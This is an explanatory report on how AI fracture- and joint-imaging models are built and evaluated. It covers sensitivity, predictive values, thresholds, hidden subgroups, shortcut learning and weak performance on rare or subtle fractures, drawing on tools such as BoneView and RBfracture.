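# How AI image-reading models perform on rare and atypical cases: fractures, cartilage and tendons

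## How a model reads a medical image and how its accuracy is measured

Doctors look for damage to bones and joints mainly with X-rays and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An X-ray is a flat shadow picture in which bone shows up white. It is quick and cheap, and it is usually the first test after an injury. MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make images of thin slices through the body, and it shows the cartilage, ligaments and tendons that an X-ray barely shows. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, read both, though at night an emergency doctor may be the first to look at an X-ray. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 2% to 9% for the share of fractures that emergency departments miss on X-rays.

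A reading model is software that takes a medical image and reports whether, and often where, a finding such as a fracture or a torn ligament is present. *AI in Musculoskeletal Imaging*, a review by Albano, Basile and colleagues (2026), concludes that detecting fractures on X-rays is the most mature use of these models in bone and joint imaging. Hospitals in Europe and the United States use commercial fracture tools every day. In the meta-analyses gathered in *Artificial Intelligence in Fracture Diagnosis on Radiographs* (Elbahi, Muhammed and colleagues, 2025), models on average detected more than 90% of fractures and correctly cleared more than 90% of unbroken bones. Those averages come mostly from ordinary injuries in ordinary patients, so they can hide much weaker results on unusual cases.

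### From X-ray to box on the screen

BoneView, a widely studied fracture tool made by the French company Gleamer, is a convenient example. In March, the American imaging-software firm DeepHealth (2026) announced its purchase of Gleamer. Suppose a woman falls on her outstretched hand, and a radiographer takes a frontal and a side X-ray of her wrist. The images go to the hospital's digital archive. A gateway then passes them to BoneView automatically, according to the 2023 clearance file published by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

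The core of the software is a convolutional neural network, a program that slides small numerical filters across the picture in many layers. Early layers respond to edges and lines, and later ones to larger patterns such as the outline of a bone or a step in it. During training, developers feed the network X-rays with known fractures, measure the error in its output, and adjust the network's internal numbers, including the filters, to reduce that error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Developers trained one recent version on 500,000 X-rays from 22 radiology departments, according to Ramadanov, John and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*. *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software*, a study of children's arm fractures, explains that the network first proposes regions of the image that might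 contain an injury and then classifies them.

The software gives each suspicious region a confidence score and uses two fixed thresholds to sort the scores into three outputs. A score of 90% or more is "positive", and the software draws a solid box around the region. A score between 50% and 90% is "doubt" and gets a dotted box. A score below 50% is "negative" and gets no box. If the end of the woman's radius (the larger forearm bone) scores 94% and her scaphoid (a small bone at the base of the thumb) scores 62%, the doctor sees one solid and one dotted box on a copy of the X-ray, next to the unmarked original. If the scaphoid scores 49%, it gets no box, just as it would at 2%.

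The percentage is a score on the maker's own scale, not the probability that the bone is broken, which also depends on how common fractures are among the patients. Gleamer chose the thresholds of 50 and 90 to balance missed fractures against false alarms. According to the FDA file, when every box is counted on adult wrists, the software detected 97.0% of the examinations with a fracture and correctly cleared 77.1% of those without. When only solid boxes are counted, it detected 93.4% and cleared 89.2%. For adult elbows, the same change cut detection from 92.4% to 53.1%, so a doctor who ignored dotted boxes would lose few of the software's detections at the wrist but many at the elbow.

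An MRI examination needs an extra step to combine its slices, because a tear may show on only a few out of a hundred. *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* (Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes MRNet, a network that computes 256 features for every slice, keeps the highest value of each feature across the stack, and turns the result into a probability. A final formula combines the probabilities from three stacks taken in different planes. *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model that takes four stacks of 32 slices. It condenses each slice, with some context from its neighbours, into a string of numbers, and a second network combines all the strings to give 23 yes-or-no answers, one for each condition. Unlike BoneView, neither model draws boxes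 on the image.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Take 1,000 invented patients with sore wrists, 200 of whom have a fracture, and a model that produces these results:

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Model negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the model detects (180 of 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of unbroken wrists that it classifies as unbroken (720 of 800, also 90%). Both are calculated down the columns, which group patients by whether they have a fracture. A doctor starts from the model's result and needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is calculated along the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right (180 of 260, or 69%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative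 results that are right (720 of 740, or 97%).

The distinction matters most for uncommon findings, because predictive values move with prevalence, the share of patients who have the finding. With sensitivity and specificity written as fractions,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Keep the model exactly as it is and change only the patients:

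| Fractures per 1,000 patients | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

In the last row, eleven out of twelve alarms are false, although the software is the same as in the other rows. The negative predictive value of 99.9% in that row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every wrist clear would reach 99%, with an overall accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. For a rare finding, sensitivity is therefore the first figure to check, along with the number of real cases it is based on.

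Published predictive values need the same care, because fractures are often far more common in test collections than in a clinic. Gurabi and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 95.6% for BoneView in a sample of emergency patients, 45% of whom had a fracture. With the same sensitivity (90.4%) and specificity (96.6%), the value would drop to about 58% if only 5% of patients had a fracture.

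Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three broken wrists score 95, 70 and 40, and three intact ones score 60, 20 and 10. The broken wrist scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one broken and one intact wrist, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The curve is drawn by varying the threshold and plotting the share of fractures detected against the share of intact wrists wrongly flagged. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but it does not show that the maker chose one. In this example, a threshold of 50 would miss the broken wrist that scored 40.

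### One output, several scores

Researchers also have to decide what to count. Suppose two patients each have a frontal and a side X-ray. The first has broken the radius and the scaphoid, and the second has broken only the radius. Every fracture is visible on both views. The software draws a box around the first patient's radius on the frontal view but marks nothing on the side view. It marks the second patient's radius on both views.

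The same boxes give four different sensitivities, depending on what is counted. Sensitivity is 100% per patient, because both patients got at least one correct box, and 75% per image, because three of the four images did. It is 67% per fracture, because the model missed the scaphoid fracture. If a patient counts as detected only when the model finds every fracture, sensitivity is 50%.

Real studies show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the first sample of Gurabi and colleagues, BoneView's sensitivity was 87.8% per fracture and 90.4% per patient. Ramadanov and colleagues scored each view of the wrist separately and got 92.0% on frontal images and 89.8% on side images. For the spine, *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* reports results for individual vertebrae. Per-patient scores overstate a model's performance most when a patient has an obvious fracture beside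 a less obvious one, which is often the one a doctor needs help with.

Measured accuracy also depends on how "doubt" outputs are counted. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, ran BoneView on 197 X-rays of hips with a fracture whose fragments had barely moved and 197 of hips without a fracture. For the hips with a fracture, the output was positive for 189, doubt for six and negative for two. For those without, it was negative for 188, doubt for eight and positive for one. They left out the doubtful results and reported 99.0% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. If doubt counts as positive, sensitivity stays at 99.0% but specificity falls to 95.4%. If only firm positives count, specificity stays at 99.5% but sensitivity falls to 95.9%. Doctors can't get both of the higher figures in practice, because they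 still have to make a decision about the doubtful patients.

### What the model is marked against

All of these figures depend on a reference standard, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score the readings. Its quality varies a good deal between studies. Ramadanov and colleagues used the radiologist's report on the same X-rays. Bien and colleagues used the majority vote of three specialists and named the lack of surgical confirmation as a main limitation. Salzmann and colleagues used the diagnosis at discharge from hospital, which could draw on later scans.

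The effect of the reference standard is clearest in scaphoid fractures, up to a fifth of which may not be visible on the first X-ray. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures* (Hernáiz Ferrer, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025) included 46 patients whose symptoms persisted although specialists had reported their X-rays as negative. CT, which builds detailed cross-sections from many X-rays, showed a fracture in 29 of them. The 46 were a selected group, so 29 in 46 is not a general miss rate. If the X-ray report had been the reference standard, all 29 would have been recorded as having no fracture, and a model would have been marked correct for each fracture it missed and charged with a false alarm for each one it detected.

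Measured accuracy also depends on where the test images come from. Developers usually set aside part of their own collection for an internal test. An external test uses images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with different scanners, imaging practices and patients. Elbahi and colleagues report that accuracy often drops on external tests. One wrist-fracture model discussed by Ramadanov and colleagues fell from 87% accuracy on the internal test to 82% on the external one. MRNet's AUC for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main stabilisers of the knee, was 0.965 on scans from its home hospital at Stanford and 0.824 on scans from a Croatian hospital. It rose to 0.911 on the Croatian scans after Bien and colleagues trained a version on Croatian data. The gap between the hospitals also reflects differences in the datasets, since the Croatian set had only one image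 stack per knee and counted partial injuries somewhat differently.

The measures described so far assess standalone performance, the accuracy of the model's output with no human reading. A reader study measures clinicians' accuracy. In the one Gleamer submitted to the FDA, 24 clinicians each read the same 480 cases twice, once with BoneView's boxes and once without, at least a month apart so that they would not remember the images. A panel of three radiologists had determined the correct answers beforehand. The design isolates the effect of the boxes well, but it does not reproduce conditions in the clinic, where readers have other patients waiting and may not open the software's output at all.

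### Rare, atypical, subtle and under-represented cases

People often lump difficult cases together, but a case can be difficult in different ways, and the remedies differ.

A rare case is a condition, injury type or patient group that makes up a very small share of the images a model processes. Vuskov and colleagues had 3,121 knee examinations for training and testing, and only 15 showed a tear of the lateral collateral ligament, on the outer side of the knee. So few examples give a model little to train on, and a sensitivity based on 15 cases is very uncertain.

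An atypical case is a known condition that looks different from usual, such as a new fracture in a deformed or previously broken bone. Wrist fractures are common, but a new one beside the metal plate from an old operation looks different from nearly all the others. Studies often exclude such patients. Gurabi and colleagues left out X-rays with casts or surgical metalwork, Salzmann and colleagues left out fractures around implants, and Hernáiz Ferrer and colleagues left out anyone with earlier wrist surgery or an old scaphoid fracture. Their figures for BoneView therefore do not cover these patients.

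Subtle fractures are hard to see whether they are rare or common. Scaphoid fractures make up about 70% of fractures of the small wrist bones, yet BoneView's sensitivity for them was 81% when specialists could settle the diagnosis from the X-ray and 61% when they needed CT. The subtlest are occult fractures, which are not visible on the X-ray. The line between subtle and occult is not sharp. BoneView flagged about 31 of the 51 fractures that CT confirmed, and specialists had called only 22 of the 51 doubtful, so the software must have flagged at least nine that they had reported as absent. Some of those may have been flagged by chance, since specificity in the same group was 64%.

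A group of patients is under-represented when it makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the patients on whom the model is used. This can happen even when the data include many images of the group. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for paediatric fracture detection*, a study protocol, reports that 30% of the 312,602 X-rays used to develop one version of BoneView came from patients under 21. That is more than 90,000 images, and the share might be ample for a general hospital. But young patients are under-represented if the model is used in a children's hospital, where they are nearly all of the patients.

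### Three ways of using a model

The harm an error causes also depends on how the output is used. In assistive reading, a clinician reads the image with the model's output in view and makes the decision, so they may still notice a fracture that the model did not mark with a box. The FDA cleared BoneView for this use.

To sort the worklist, the software moves suspicious images to the front of the queue. A clinician still reads every image, so a fracture the software misses is reported later. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, reported that the average wait for a report on X-rays showing a fracture fell from about two days in 2022, before it introduced such a system, to under eight hours in 2025. The comparison had no control group. Waits for X-rays without a fracture also fell, which suggests that something besides sorting changed too.

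In autonomous reading, staff act on the model's result for some patients without a clinician reading the image, so nobody can catch a finding the model misses. The Lithuanian company Oxipit (2026) sells software that reports healthy chest X-rays this way. Its product for bones and joints, announced in February, only flags suspicious X-rays and checks the radiologist's finished report against the image.

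## Why errors concentrate in unusual cases

Image-reading models tend to make more errors on unusual images for several reasons. Some arise during training, and others come from developers' choices about which findings the model reports and where to set its threshold. The usual way of testing models then hides much of the problem.

### Averages in training and testing

The error that training reduces is called the loss, a number that is small when the output is right and large when it is confidently wrong. The standard method, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, analyse in detail, minimises the average loss over all the training images. When the images fall into groups, that average is

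average loss = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the images × the average loss within the group).

Suppose common types make up 98% of the fractures in a training set and have an average loss of 0.20, while a rare type makes up 2% and has an average loss of 1.50. The overall average is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 1.50 = 0.226. Halving the loss on the rare type would lower the average by 0.015. Reducing the loss on the common types by 8% would lower it slightly more. If the network can't do both, training favours the small improvement on common fractures, even if the rare type is more dangerous, because the formula doesn't account for danger.

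Sohoni and colleagues proved that the effect can be extreme by constructing examples in which a simple linear classifier's accuracy on the rare group falls towards zero as the group's share of the data does. On the same data, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group keeps that accuracy close to 100%, so the data contained the information needed to classify the rare group. Such methods require developers to know or estimate which group each image belongs to. The examples are artificial, and a large modern network can often fit both groups in its training set. But a network that fits a handful of rare images may have memorised them without learning to recognise new cases.

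Testing involves the same kind of average. Take a test set of 1,000 fractures, 20 of them rare:

| | Fractures | Sensitivity | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 980 | 92% | about 902 |
| Rare type | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 90.7% | about 907 |

A model that missed all 20 rare fractures would still score 90.2%, and one that detected rare and common fractures equally well would score 92%. With 1,000 fractures, the margin of error around 90.7% is about 1.8 percentage points either way, so readers couldn't reliably tell these models apart by their overall scores. Reporting the rare type separately reveals the problem, but 20 cases are too few to measure it precisely. Detecting five of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 11% to 47%.

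### Groups hidden inside one label

Performance on rare fractures can be measured separately only if someone has marked which fractures are rare, and most test sets record only "fracture" or "no fracture". In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used three methods to look for hidden stratification, in which a good average hides poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup.

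One way to check a model's accuracy on each subtype is to have a radiologist label the subtypes in a test set. A hip-fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but 91.1% of cervical fractures (which cross the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. The team also trained a network on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the wear-and-tear form of arthritis.

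Another method was to look for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a chest X-ray model noticed that most of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The model therefore performed worst on patients who generally had not been treated yet, for whom detection matters most.

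In the last method, a program did the search by grouping images according to how similarly the network represented them, then comparing the groups' error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. It barely separated the known subtypes in MURA.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance gaps of up to 20% and linked weak subgroups to four features: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlates such as a chest drain. The MURA dataset had poor labels for degenerative disease. When a radiologist checked them, 92% of the images with a fracture were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative disease were. Training therefore taught the network to treat many arthritic joints as normal. The labels probably missed these cases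 because radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports, so this gap may do patients little harm.

An average can also hide poor performance on difficult cases. *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection* (2021) tested a model named DeepWrist on two separate sets of patients. On ordinary cases, the model had an AUC of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 97%. On cases where a radiologist could not settle the diagnosis from the X-ray and the patient needed CT, the AUC was 0.84 and the sensitivity was 60%, with a wide margin of error (40% to 80%). Pooling the two sets gave an AUC of 0.97, which looks as good as the results of studies that never separated out the difficult cases.

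Those experiments used networks from the late 2010s and early 2020s, and later work has mostly confirmed their results. Hernáiz Ferrer and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in 2025 when they tested BoneView on scaphoid fractures that needed CT. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), other teams have found the chest-drain pattern in a second public collection and something similar in newer models that learn from images paired with text.

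The view of which groups to check has changed. In 2022 some of the same researchers audited the Adelaide hip model again, on 400 X-rays (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*). They found nothing obviously wrong when they split the results by age, sex and fracture type. Then a radiologist went through the errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. Six of the 400 images showed either a severely deformed hip joint or Paget's disease, in which bone renews itself abnormally and becomes thick and misshapen. The model was wrong on half of those six, compared with 2.5% of the whole set, so 1.5% of the images produced about three of its ten errors. Six cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they revealed a weakness that nobody had thought to list in advance.

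Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 223,228 chest X-rays to search automatically for groups of images on which a model that detects an enlarged heart performs poorly. When they split the test images by recorded details such as age, sex, race and type of view, the model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. Across 15 groups found by a program, it ranged from 10% to 98%. Part of that spread results from how the groups were formed, because the program used the model's own scores, and a group of high-scoring images will always have a high sensitivity. Still, the way the image was taken and the presence of medical devices characterised the groups better than the patients' demographics did, and some weak groups matched none of the recorded details. Working hospitals often cannot even split images by recorded details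 because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Metadata*, information about the patient and the scanner is frequently missing.

### Findings outside the model's list

The Adelaide model was at least designed to detect the relevant finding, a fracture, though Paget's disease had altered the bones. A model can also be given images of a disease that it has no way to report.

In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues tested Smarturgences, a commercial tool from the French company Milvue, on ten mock versions of the rapid-reading part of the British qualifying examination, each with 30 X-rays. Milvue had trained the tool on more than 600,000 X-rays to mark seven findings: fractures, dislocations, fluid in a joint and four chest conditions. One X-ray in the test showed Paget's disease of the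 pelvis, which was not among those findings. Of 26 recently qualified radiologists, 25 read it correctly, while the tool classified the image as normal.

In a sense the software had not malfunctioned, because it had outputs for only seven findings and Paget's disease was not one of them. A pelvis without a fracture or dislocation should score low on all seven. But the doctor then sees an X-ray with no boxes, exactly as for a healthy pelvis. A negative result from a tool like this means only that it detected none of the listed findings, and the X-ray may still be abnormal.

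The fixed list accounts for only a small part of the tool's errors, though. On the images it could process, its accuracy was 79.5%, against 84.8% for the average radiologist. It misread 14 of the 148 images that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. Ten of those errors were false alarms. Of the four missed findings, one was the Paget's disease and the other three were fractures, which Milvue had trained the tool to detect. But it correctly read ten of the 20 images that most radiologists misread. The examinations were also hard, and the average radiologist passed only four of the ten. The tool passed two, even with the images it could not process left out of its score.

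The tool also has to recognise when an image is outside its remit. Shelmerdine and colleagues included 42 X-rays of body parts it was not certified to read. The tool declined to read 41 of them but marked a possible collapsed lung on the other, a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen.

These scores are for a 2022 version. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* (2022) reported that Milvue was already improving the training and hoped to add X-rays of the spine. Adding diseases to a model's list of possible outputs helps with those diseases, but any model with a fixed list will eventually be given an image of a disease that isn't on it. General-purpose models that answer in free text aren't limited to a list, but they may still fail to recognise a disease they can name.

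### Shortcuts

The chest drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a finding in the training images without being part of it. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, even one a doctor would not consider evidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other documented shortcuts, including the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, and the letters radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right.

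*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough test on fractures, and used 23,602 hip X-rays. A network identified the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A separate program predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 using only hospital data, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the request.

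To test how much of the 0.78 came from the fractures themselves, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which the patients without a fracture resembled those with one. Matching them by age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Matching them also by weight for height, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital factors lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. The network had apparently been recognising the kind of patient who tends to have a fracture and the scanners typically used to image them.

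When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on the Adelaide hip model, however, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer factors to match. That model was trained on 4,861 fracture images, compared with 572 for the network that failed. The failed network also used X-rays shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have blurred fine fracture lines. Either difference could explain why the Adelaide model learned to detect fractures while the other network relied on factors associated with them.

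A shortcut gives the right answer as long as the patient takes the usual route through the hospital. If someone with a broken hip limps into an outpatient clinic, the scanner, department and paperwork will match those of a patient without a fracture, and a model that relies on those signs will give the X-ray a low fracture score. Such patients are few, so these errors hardly affect the model's average performance. The body part may also work as a shortcut. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) describes a classifier that received patient details along with the X-ray. The bone's name was the most predictive of those details, which the paper lists as a limitation because the model can use the name to infer how common each type of injury is in that bone. A model that relies on these frequencies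 would tend to score a fracture too low in a bone that rarely breaks.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a single disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Every model tested also changed its estimates for diseases that the software had not added. These included two "foundation" models, which developers train broadly so that others can adapt them. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since certain chest diseases occur together, but the estimates changed for every disease tested.

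### Thresholds set on other patients

The 2022 audit of the Adelaide model included an external test on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford, 40 of which showed a fracture. The AUC was 0.980, close to the 0.994 in Adelaide. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, a score of 0.62, the model missed ten of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75.0% instead of 95.5%.

The model still scored most broken hips higher than intact ones, but it scored them lower than it would have in Adelaide, and a quarter of them fell below the threshold. To get sensitivity back above 95%, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They did not establish why the scores had shifted, but a difference in how common fractures were can't be the reason, because about half the images in both test sets showed one. They judged that the drop in sensitivity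 would make the model unusable at Stanford unless someone set a new threshold with local images.

The same thing can happen within one hospital, where the model applies one threshold to every type of patient and injury. Among the groups Bissoto and colleagues found, two had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.82), but at the shared threshold the model detected 59% of the enlarged hearts in one and 22% in the other. BoneView also fits this pattern. Ignoring its dotted boxes loses far more fractures at the elbow than at the wrist, so many more of the elbow fractures must score just below the upper threshold.

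Developers usually choose a threshold by its results across all their patients, so it depends mostly on the common injuries. The DeepWrist team, for example, picked the value that gave the best overall balance between missed fractures and false alarms on its development images. If a rare injury tends to score lower than a common one, a threshold chosen this way will miss a larger share of the rare cases, even when the network has detected something suspicious.

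### Rarity and subtlety as separate causes

Rare injuries are often hard to see as well, which makes it easy to blame one property for the effects of the other. The 2019 results from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues help to separate them:

| Group | Share of positive images | Result for the group | Result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware in a limb | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Degenerative joint disease in a limb | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |
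| Hip fracture below the bony prominences of the upper thigh bone | 5% | Sensitivity 95.7% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| Subtle hip fracture | 6% | Sensitivity 90.0% | Sensitivity 98.1% |

Metal plates and screws were uncommon, but the network detected them almost perfectly because nothing else on an X-ray looks like bright metal. It did much worse on degenerative disease, even though that was four times as common. The subtlety of the disease may explain part of the gap, but poor labels also contributed. The two hip groups were about equally rare, and the model did better on the one defined by location than on the one defined by being hard to see. With 29 and 38 cases, however, that difference could be due to chance.

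Sohoni and colleagues make the same distinction in theory, between dataset imbalance, where a model does badly on a group because training gives it little weight, and inherent hardness, where the group's images closely resemble those of another class. Giving the group more weight in training can correct the first problem. Inherent hardness sets a minimum error that no model working from those images can get below. If a fracture leaves no trace on the X-ray, the image is the same as one of an intact bone, so any model must give both the same answer.

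Comparing a model with people gives a rough indication of why it makes errors. Nearly all the radiologists recognised the Paget's disease that Smarturgences missed, so the disease was visible in the image and the error came from what the tool had learned to report. The difficult wrist fractures were hard for people too. DeepWrist detected 60% of them, while two radiologists detected only 40% each. These images didn't seem very different from the software's training images either, since disagreement among several networks, which the researchers used as a warning sign, separated difficult cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of just 0.62. More training images would probably help a model detect a rare but visible injury, but a patient whose fracture doesn't show on the X-ray needs a CT or MRI scan.

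## Uncommon and hard-to-see fractures

A fracture tool can detect nine in ten fractures across a hospital's patients and still miss about half of those in one particular bone. Bruun, Müller and colleagues (2026) found this when they ran a commercial tool on the X-rays of 2,783 consecutive injured patients, mostly adults, from seven Danish hospitals. The reference standard was the hospital's report, which drew on an emergency doctor, a senior orthopaedic surgeon and a radiology expert. Overall sensitivity was 89% (95% interval 87% to 91%) and specificity was 88% (86% to 89%).

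### Results by bone

Sensitivity was much lower for the small bones of the wrist and foot. Among the eight carpal bones of the wrist, it ranged from 25% (1% to 81%) for a pooled group of "other carpals" to 75% (43% to 95%) for the triquetrum, on the little-finger side. Among the tarsal bones, which form the heel and the middle of the foot, it ranged from 0% (0% to 60%) for the medial cuneiform, on the inner side of the midfoot, to 53% (27% to 79%) for the talus, the bone under the shin.

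The 25% and 0% results are each consistent with a group of only four fractures, so they are weak evidence on their own. The talus result, consistent with eight of 15 fractures detected, is more informative. Its whole interval lies below the tool's average, and the tool's detection rate was no higher for any other tarsal bone. Part of the gap comes from scoring each bone separately, which is stricter than scoring each patient.

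Bruun and colleagues describe the pattern as poor accuracy on short, irregular bones. One likely reason is that these bones overlap on an X-ray, so one can hide a crack in another. *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for a similar pattern. The bones' normal shape also varies a good deal from person to person. But many of them rarely break, so a model probably sees few examples in training, and these results can't separate the effect of anatomy from the effect of having few examples. The end of the radius is both simpler in shape and much more often broken, and BoneView detected 92% of fractures there on the frontal X-rays that Ramadanov and colleagues tested.

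*External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) found that, around the hip, sensitivity was high for thigh bone fractures and lower for pelvic fractures. The study covered 642 consecutive patients with a median age of 82. Its reference standard prioritized MRI, then CT, then X-rays, so it could include some fractures that an X-ray alone would have left uncertain.

| Site of fracture | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
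|---|---|---|
| Neck of the thigh bone | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Trochanteric region, just below the neck | 92% | 82% to 97% |
| Pelvis | 82% | 70% to 91% |
| Acetabulum (the hip socket) | 58% | 28% to 85% |
| All sites | 87% | 83% to 91% |

The figure for the acetabulum, or hip socket, is consistent with seven of 12 fractures being detected. Fractures there are uncommon, and on a frontal X-ray the head of the thigh bone partly covers the socket's curved surface. Within each region, most of the missed fractures were subtle types, such as a break high on the neck of the thigh bone or on one side of the front of the pelvis. Rarity can't explain the misses in the neck of the thigh bone, which is one of the most common fracture sites in old people.

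The spine is another place where common fractures are hard to detect. *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* (2024) found that a model working from side views detected 63.2% of fractured vertebrae in the lower back and 50.6% in the chest region, where ribs and lungs overlap the bone. Adding the frontal view raised these figures to 72.4% and 60.6%, with a few more false alarms. Sensitivity was lowest, at 40%, for the mildest crush fractures in the chest region. A later review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026), still describes results for ribs and spines as weaker and more variable than those for limbs.

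In the foot, the injuries that worry doctors most involve two rows of joints. The Lisfranc joints connect the midfoot to the long bones leading to the toes, and the Chopart joint lies further back, between the midfoot and the heel and ankle bones. Damage to either is easy to miss on an X-ray. Paul Botti and colleagues in Geneva tested BoneView on 701 emergency foot and ankle examinations of adults, with cone-beam CT (a compact form of CT) and clinical follow-up as the reference standard. Morton (2026), in *ECR: AI comparable to radiologists in detecting foot fractures*, reported the results from a congress in March:

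| | BoneView sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 74.3% | 84.0% |
| Lisfranc injuries | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| Chopart injuries | 62.1% | 82.8% |

Neither midfoot difference was statistically significant (p = 0.453 and p = 0.18). The Lisfranc percentages are consistent with 17 and 21 injuries detected out of 26. The congress report counts 22 Lisfranc fractures, so the 26 may include injuries without a fracture. The overall gap of about ten percentage points is more reliable because it is based on 319 fractures. BoneView also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 83%, compared with 95.5% for the radiologists. The sensitivities of both BoneView and the radiologists look low compared with those in other studies, probably in part because CT revealed fractures that a reference standard based on X-rays would have missed.

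### Subtle and multiple fractures

Al Hajaj and colleagues compared RBfracture, a tool made by the Danish company Radiobotics, with radiologists' reports on 2,054 limb examinations from early 2024 at Kettering General Hospital in England. Specialists reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. The tool missed 54 of 563 fractures, and 50 of those were either subtle or had broken ends that had hardly moved apart. Most were in the wrist and hand, followed by the ankle and knee.

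These counts don't give the tool's sensitivity for subtle fractures, because the team did not sort the 509 fractures the tool detected into the same categories. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms* (2025) reports the share of subtle findings among both misses and correct detections for BoneView and RBfracture. Subtle findings made up 66% of BoneView's misses but only 20% of its correct detections. For RBfracture, the shares were 70% and 18%. If each tool's overall sensitivity were 90%, these shares would imply a sensitivity of roughly 70% to 73% for subtle findings and 95% to 96% for the rest. The researchers counted any doubtful output as positive, so the software did not flag the missed findings even as doubtful.

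Of the 54 fractures missed in Kettering, 33 led to follow-up at a fracture clinic, eight to a CT or MRI scan and three to hospital admission. Al Hajaj and colleagues conclude that missed fractures had more serious consequences than false alarms, but their outcome counts don't clearly support this. Of the 58 patients with a false alarm, 31 had outpatient follow-up, eight had a scan and six were admitted to hospital, though some may have needed that care for other reasons. The counts don't measure harm from delayed treatment, the main danger of a missed fracture.

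In patients with several fractures, an obvious break can draw attention away from a smaller one. *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures* (Luiken, Lemke and colleagues, 2025) compared BoneView, RBfracture and Rayvolve (made by the French company AZmed) on the same 1,037 adults at a university hospital in Munich. For multiple fractures, the three tools' AUCs were only 0.64 to 0.73.

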